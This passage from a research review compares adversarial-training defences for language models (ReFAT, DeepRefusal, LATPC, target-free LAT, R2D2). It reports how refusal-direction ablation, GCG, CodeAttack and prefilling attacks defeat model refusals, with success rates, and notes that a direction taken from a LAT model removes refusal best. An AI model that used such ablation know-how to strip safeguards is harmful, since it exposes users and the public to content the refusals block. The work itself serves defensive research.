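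If ReFAT worked nearly as well with a random vector in place of the refusal direction, the refusal direction would have contributed almost nothing, because a random vector takes even less compute to obtain. If it worked much worse, ReFAT would be a good example of an interpretability finding that replaces a compute-intensive search.

### DeepRefusal, LATPC and target-free LAT

DeepRefusal builds on the refusal direction and on an earlier finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports checks of both before describing the method. On 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, prefilling more harmful tokens raised the attack's success rate, and jailbreak prompts made the activations less similar to the refusal direction.

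DeepRefusal also comes closest to testing whether the choice of direction matters, because it compares the fixed direction with poorer ones that were computed separately for each layer or recomputed during training. Against the ablation attack, only the fixed direction improved on training with harmful openings alone. Against CodeAttack, even the poorer directions gave most of the protection, which suggests that the exact direction matters less for jailbreaks that arrive as text. Both conclusions are tentative because they rest on one model. The poorer directions were also still estimates of the refusal direction, so the comparison doesn't show how an unrelated direction would perform.

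LATPC also meets the conditions on timing and content, since it starts from the difference between harmful and harmless activations. Yi and colleagues added a step that keeps only the dimensions in which this difference varies least, but their tests gave little support for it.

For target-free LAT, Chen and colleagues reject the single refusal direction but rely on older findings about layers. Several studies from 2019 onwards suggest that a model's shallow layers mainly encode meaning, while decisions about behaviour emerge deeper. Chen and colleagues therefore perturb layer 10 and measure the effect at layer 20. They use the same two layers in all three models, although Qwen2.5-7B has fewer layers than the other two. Their published sensitivity tests vary the number of directions, the strength of the perturbation and the batch size, but not the layers, so there is no evidence that the finding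 improved the method.

Chen and colleagues interpreted the learned directions only after the search had found them, so their interpretation helps explain the method but didn't guide the search. They compared the distinctive words in the answers each direction produced and identified directions associated with other languages, role-play, code and direct compliance.

| Method | Finding came first? | Design uses its content? | Better than a version without it? |
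|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | No refusal finding involved | No | Does not apply |
| Targeted LAT | Yes, general findings about fine-tuning | No, only as motivation | Does not apply |
| ReFAT | Yes | Yes | Cheaper than a search and stronger against ablation; no test with an unrelated direction |
| LATPC | Yes | Yes | Selecting dimensions shows little benefit |
| DeepRefusal | Yes | Yes | Probably, against ablation; one model tested |
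| Target-free LAT | Yes, findings about layers | Only in the choice of two layers | Untested |

### What LAT does to the refusal direction

Other researchers have used interpretability to study trained models rather than to design the training. Abbas and colleagues (ICLR 2025 workshop) expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, which would make refusal harder to remove. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with further embedding-space training, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4.

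Abbas and colleagues took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the difference in activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. In the LAT model, the top two directions accounted for 54% and 20% of the variance, compared with 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% after embedding-space training. LAT had therefore concentrated refusal in two directions, the opposite of what they had expected.

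Next they computed a refusal direction for each model at layer 14, removed it at every layer and token, and sent 520 harmful requests. They also attacked each model with the other models' directions. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model still refused, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
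|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 (16.9 to 23.9) | 20.4 (16.9 to 23.9) | 10.8 (8.1 to 13.4) |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1 (33.9 to 42.3) | 24.0 (20.4 to 27.7) | 13.7 (10.7 to 16.6) |
| LAT | 16.9 (13.7 to 20.1) | 25.8 (22.0 to 29.5) | 16.9 (13.7 to 20.1) |

Abbas and colleagues concluded that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to having its own refusal direction removed. Embedding-space training clearly did better on this test, but the intervals for LAT and the original model overlap, and the 3.5-point gap between them is only about 1.4 standard errors. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because the team trained each version once.

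The conclusion also assumes that the attacker uses only the refusal direction computed from the model under attack. An attacker with a model's weights can use any direction, and the one from the LAT model worked best against all three models. With that direction removed, the LAT model refused 16.9% of requests, compared with 13.7% for the model trained with embedding-space attacks and 10.8% for the original. LAT was the most robust of the three on this measure, although its lead over embedding-space training is within the margin of error. An attacker would need a LAT version of the model to compute the direction, but training one takes only a few GPU hours.

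A forum post about the same study, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation*, describes LAT's encoding of refusal as "more distributed" and calls the LAT model the most robust of the three. The workshop paper describes the encoding as concentrated and the model as more vulnerable to its own direction. The SVD figures fit either description. Refusal is more concentrated in the LAT model in that the top two directions account for more of the variance than in the other models. It is also more distributed, because the second direction has a much larger share, so refusal is spread over two directions instead of one. Terms like "distributed" and "concentrated" are therefore too loose to predict how robust a model will be.

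When Abbas and colleagues computed and removed a direction at layers 2 to 4, the LAT model gave unusually many invalid responses. Training had perturbed layer 4, but that doesn't explain the result at layers 2 and 3. Layer 14 remained the most effective place to attack all three models, so LAT doesn't seem to have moved refusal to other layers.

### What R2D2 does to it

R2D2 trains a model against attacks found by searching over words, so its design doesn't draw on interpretability. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how R2D2 changes the way a model controls refusal. They trained low-rank adapters on Mistral-7B with R2D2 and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and examined both models at several points in training.

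At each point, they computed difference-in-means directions for many layers and template tokens. They then discarded every direction whose removal changed the model's answers to safe prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.10. They scored the rest by how well each one controlled refusal and kept the best.

The replayed GCG test generated attack prompts once and used them on every saved model. The fresh GCG test ran the attack again on the model being tested. Helpfulness is the average score, from 0 to 2, that human raters gave to answers to 60 harmless prompts.

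| R2D2 training step | 30 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed GCG success | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Fresh GCG success | not tested | 0% | not tested | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest requests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 0 | not given | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Layer of the best direction | 24 | 23 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, every attack failed because the model was useless. The attacks began to work as it became helpful again. At step 500, fresh GCG attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with the 6.3% Mazeika and colleagues reported for their R2D2 model. Differences in training, such as the low-rank adapters, may explain much of the gap, so these findings may not apply to the original model.

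The best direction moved from a late layer to the earliest one between steps 100 and 250. Lan and colleagues describe this as a reorganisation of the geometry of refusal. A more modest reading is that the late directions stopped meeting the KL limit, leaving only weak candidates. The best direction's score fell from about 1.9 to 1.1, and the part of the score that measures control over refusal fell from about 0.97 to 0.20. Lan and colleagues also note that late layers could still separate harmful from harmless prompts.

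They also tested two simple explanations of R2D2's robustness and found evidence against both. The first was that R2D2 spreads refusal over more directions, but the effective rank of the candidate directions stayed near 1.24 instead of growing. The second was that R2D2 turns the refusal direction away from its starting point, but at step 500 the largest rotation was smaller for R2D2 (42.6°) than for ordinary fine-tuning (53.3°), which was much less robust to the replayed attacks.

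Lan and colleagues averaged over prompts before comparing directions, so their rank result is weak evidence about individual requests. Averaging hides differences between prompts, which may be why one direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in their data but only about half in the per-pair data of Abbas and colleagues.

The intervention results are harder to reconcile with earlier work. Models complied when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, but the step-500 model refused far more when Lan and colleagues removed the top three directions at the selected layer. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 22.8% to 96.8%, replayed GCG attacks stopped working, and helpfulness fell from 1.12 to 0.42. Removing these directions at the first layer may have disrupted how the model reads a prompt, causing it to refuse. Whatever the cause, they behave differently from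 the direction that ReFAT removes.

The comparison also lacks a model trained on refusals without an adversary. UltraChat contains ordinary conversations, so there was no reason to expect fine-tuning on it to make the model robust, and the differences between the two models may come from refusal training itself rather than from the adversary. Lan and colleagues studied one model with one random seed, and they don't claim that other models would behave the same way.

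### How the choice of training data shapes the direction

The refusal direction can change during adversarial training for reasons other than the adversary. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three post-training methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. An analysis of LAT or R2D2 therefore needs a control model trained on the same data without the adversary.

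The training data may also explain why one direction controls refusal so strongly. Refusals in training data tend to begin in the same few ways. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct and found that these repetitive openings are associated with gradients that push the activations in similar directions, which leaves a refusal mechanism that is easy to remove. In controlled fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings could make refusals harder to remove by ablation.

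Labunets measures this with the stable rank. For a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

which is 1 when everything lies along one direction and grows as the variation spreads out. It is also 1 divided by the top direction's share of the total. The shares that Abbas and colleagues report therefore imply a stable rank of about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the original model and 2.3 for embedding-space training. The refusal rates after each model lost its own direction follow the same order, at 16.9%, 20.4% and 38.1%. This fits Labunets's account, but three models are very few, and Labunets measured gradients and activation changes instead of differences between prompts.

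Varied refusals can't explain ReFAT's lead over refusal training, because Yu and colleagues trained both on the same refusals. Training on varied refusals might still give the same protection without any perturbation. Nobody has published a comparison of that approach with ReFAT, and an effect in a one-billion-parameter model may not carry over to larger ones.

### Does ReFAT count as a practical success?

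Yu and colleagues present ReFAT as a success for interpretability, claiming in their ICLR 2025 paper that it demonstrates "the potential of mechanistic interpretability in improving the transparency and reliability" of AI systems. The order of the research supports them. Researchers first found a direction in the model's activations and showed that removing it disables refusal. They then used that knowledge to train models by subtracting the direction instead of searching for attacks. The same finding exposed a weakness in existing defences, since the ablation attack still succeeded 45.0% of the time against the LAT model that Yu and colleagues tested.

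Critics such as Stephen Casper, who led the first LAT experiments on large language models and helped supervise the work on targeted LAT, ask interpretability researchers to show gains over baselines that don't use interpretability. ReFAT's results by this standard are mixed. Gradient-based methods defend against GCG nearly as well. Brugere and colleagues tested ReFAT mainly against attacks that edit the weights, and it often scored below the undefended model.

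Chen and colleagues object to basing training on the finding. They write that a method guided by one refusal direction "can only ablate safety alignment and tends to induce direct compliance". If they are right, a defence based on an accurate finding about refusal can still be too narrow.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. A sceptic could call the refusal direction a simple statistic that an engineer might have tried anyway, since it is the difference between two averages and a trainer can compute it without knowing which attention heads write it or why. But computing the direction does not show that removing it makes a model answer harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues showed that with interventions, and their result is the reason to train against this direction rather than any other.

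The size of ReFAT's gain is easier to settle than the definition. Training a model using ReFAT with an unrelated direction of the same length, for comparison, would probably take less than three GPU hours, though testing it with GCG would take much longer.
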